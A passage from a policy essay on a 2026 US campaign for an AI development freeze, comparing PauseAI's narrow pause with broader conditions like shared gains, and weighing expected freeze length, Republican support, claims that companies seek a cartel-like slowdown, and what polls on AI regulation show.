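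### Vague terms and endless freezes

PauseAI's leaders chose the opposite strategy. Da Rui and Fournes defend the pause as a demand "simple and concrete enough to organise a movement around". "Freeze AI" is also simple, but it is not very concrete once shared benefits become a condition. Congress could offer a $50 tax credit and claim to have shared the gains, and the coalition would have no agreed text to cite in rejecting the offer.

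Each extra condition may also prolong the halt. Suppose that a condition takes *T* years to meet on average, with the same chance of success in every year, and that progress on one condition has no effect on the others. The average wait until three such conditions have all been met is

*T* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 1.83 *T*

If *T* is five years, a freeze lasts five years on average with one condition and about nine with three. If Congress put all three conditions in one bill, the extra two might add no time, though the bill would be harder to pass.

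The result changes if one condition is much harder than the rest. If safety takes 30 years on average and the other two conditions take five each, the average wait for all three is about 31 years, only about one year longer than for safety alone. The risk of an endless freeze therefore comes mainly from the hardest condition. PauseAI's hardest condition is almost certainly the technical one, so a pause under its narrower demand could easily last longer than the freeze demanded in October.

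In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026), who has long studied how AI might develop, says people worry too much about a very long halt to AI. She considers the risk low because a society that stopped AI would hardly forget about it. She compares the worriers to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks stopping dangerous AI too late would be far worse than stopping too much of it.

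A ban can outlast its purpose even if people haven't forgotten it. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban lasted more than fifty years, although engineers had learned to make quieter aircraft. Few people had a strong interest in lifting it. AI would have much richer supporters, which makes so long a halt less likely, but workers whose jobs were protected by a freeze could also come to defend it. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether one considers protecting those jobs part of the freeze's purpose.

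For people mainly worried about extinction, the opposite outcome may be worse. A campaign with several demands can trade some for others. If the companies offered a dividend and a public board in return for an early restart, many supporters might accept, and safety would come second. Irreplaceable's "hard line" is meant to rule out such a deal, though its partners won't develop their shared policy until 2027. Some of Grace's acquaintances treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god", but she doesn't think involving ordinary people is very dangerous. The October walkout gives her view some support, since KQED's reporters heard an organiser from Stop the AI Race, a group focused on frontier development, at the same rally as people with signs about water. A march in San Francisco on 14 November again mixed safety demands with broader ones.

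### Republicans and the choice of issues

A federal freeze needs Republican votes, and broad demands could lose some of them. Republicans have sponsored bills on testing frontier models, but most would find it much harder to support a levy that takes half of each large AI company's shares. Nuala O'Connor, the governance expert, told Newsweek that there "seems to be bipartisan support for safety requirements". She mentioned independent testing and incident reports as possible rules, but not profit sharing.

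A broad agenda can appeal to conservatives as well as the left. The backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders as well as Progressive Democrats of America and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. FLI and PauseAI also back it. These groups span a wider political range than Irreplaceable's listed partners. Conservatives who would reject a new tax might well support rules to protect children or to keep people in charge of machines, so a campaign's political reach depends heavily on which issues it adds.

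Politicians may also be more cautious than their voters. Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) quotes a complaint that candidates were avoiding AI, an issue with "broad bipartisan support among voters", because they feared attack ads funded by a few AI billionaires and companies. If that is the main obstacle, narrowing the demand won't help much, since the companies could spend just as much against a pure safety pause.

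### Suspicion of the companies

Some critics on the left distrusted the September warnings. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in The American Prospect, said the warnings had produced "mass panic", the worst setting for good policy. Wimbish and Dayen suggested that money might be the real reason for a slowdown, since Anthropic and OpenAI were spending investors' funds very fast. Amodei wanted the biggest firms to be able to coordinate openly, and there were signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body. Wimbish and Dayen called this "cartelization". When Amodei said that the government and the public "need to have a stake" in AI, they took it as a call for taxpayers' money.

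The financial explanation is plausible because rivals that all want to spend less on the next model would benefit from agreeing to slow down, as cartel members benefit from agreeing to produce less. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 fits this explanation less well, because a company short of cash would normally want to sell shares. But he may have expected a poor price after weeks of talk about extinction. The companies' finances cannot explain why Coxon resigned.

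In a statement that Common Dreams published, Fight for the Future said that AI "doomerism" was "going mainstream" and distinguished the danger from the people describing it. That distinction doesn't settle which policy to support, and a bad motive matters to that choice because a company can be honest about a risk and still propose the remedy that suits it best.

A freeze could suit the leading companies, since it would protect their lead and save them the cost of the next training run. Critics of the broad demand tend to miss that it makes a halt much less attractive as a way to protect profits, because the companies must share their gains before they can resume. A pure safety pause has no such safeguard unless Congress adds one.

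Wimbish and Dayen themselves preferred existing laws. Antitrust law could stop companies from colluding, and O'Connor likewise expects restraints to rely on targeted tools such as product liability and export controls. These have the advantage of being available now. Product liability works well when a faulty model causes a loss that its maker can pay for, but it works badly for catastrophic risk, because a company can lose no more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

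### What the polls measure

Supporters of regulation and supporters of a pause both claim to have the public behind them. In the Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek reported in December 2026, 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Newsweek gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions. If Quinnipiac interviewed 1,000 people, a typical number for a national poll, random error on the 91% would be about

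1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or 2 percentage points either way. The sample would have to be very odd to overturn a majority of that size.

The breadth of the word "guardrails" is a bigger source of doubt. The question also mentions no drawbacks, whereas a freeze would delay products that many people want. The trust figure bears more directly on the October protesters' complaint about who decides. If both figures come from the same respondents, at least 65% of them hold both views (91 + 74 − 100). That would be a clear majority who want rules and don't trust the executives to write them, but it wouldn't show that they support a halt.

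The best-known figures on support for a pause come from polls that PauseAI cited in October 2024, in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported one. PauseAI repeated that range in 2025. The respondents answered at least two years before the walkout, when AI models were much weaker and far fewer people used them at work. Support could have risen or fallen since then, because people now have more reason to fear AI but would also lose more if it were halted.

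FLI's 2025 poll covered both, so it is more useful for comparing them. Support for robust regulation (73%) was only nine points higher than support for holding off on superintelligence (64%). But superintelligence does not exist yet, and a person can oppose it while still wanting next year's model to be better at spotting tumours.

None of these figures shows how many Americans would support the October freeze. To find out, pollsters would have to ask whether Congress should stop companies from training new AI models until it has passed safety rules and shared the gains, even if China carries on. They could leave out the condition about sharing the gains for half the sample to see whether it raises or lowers support.
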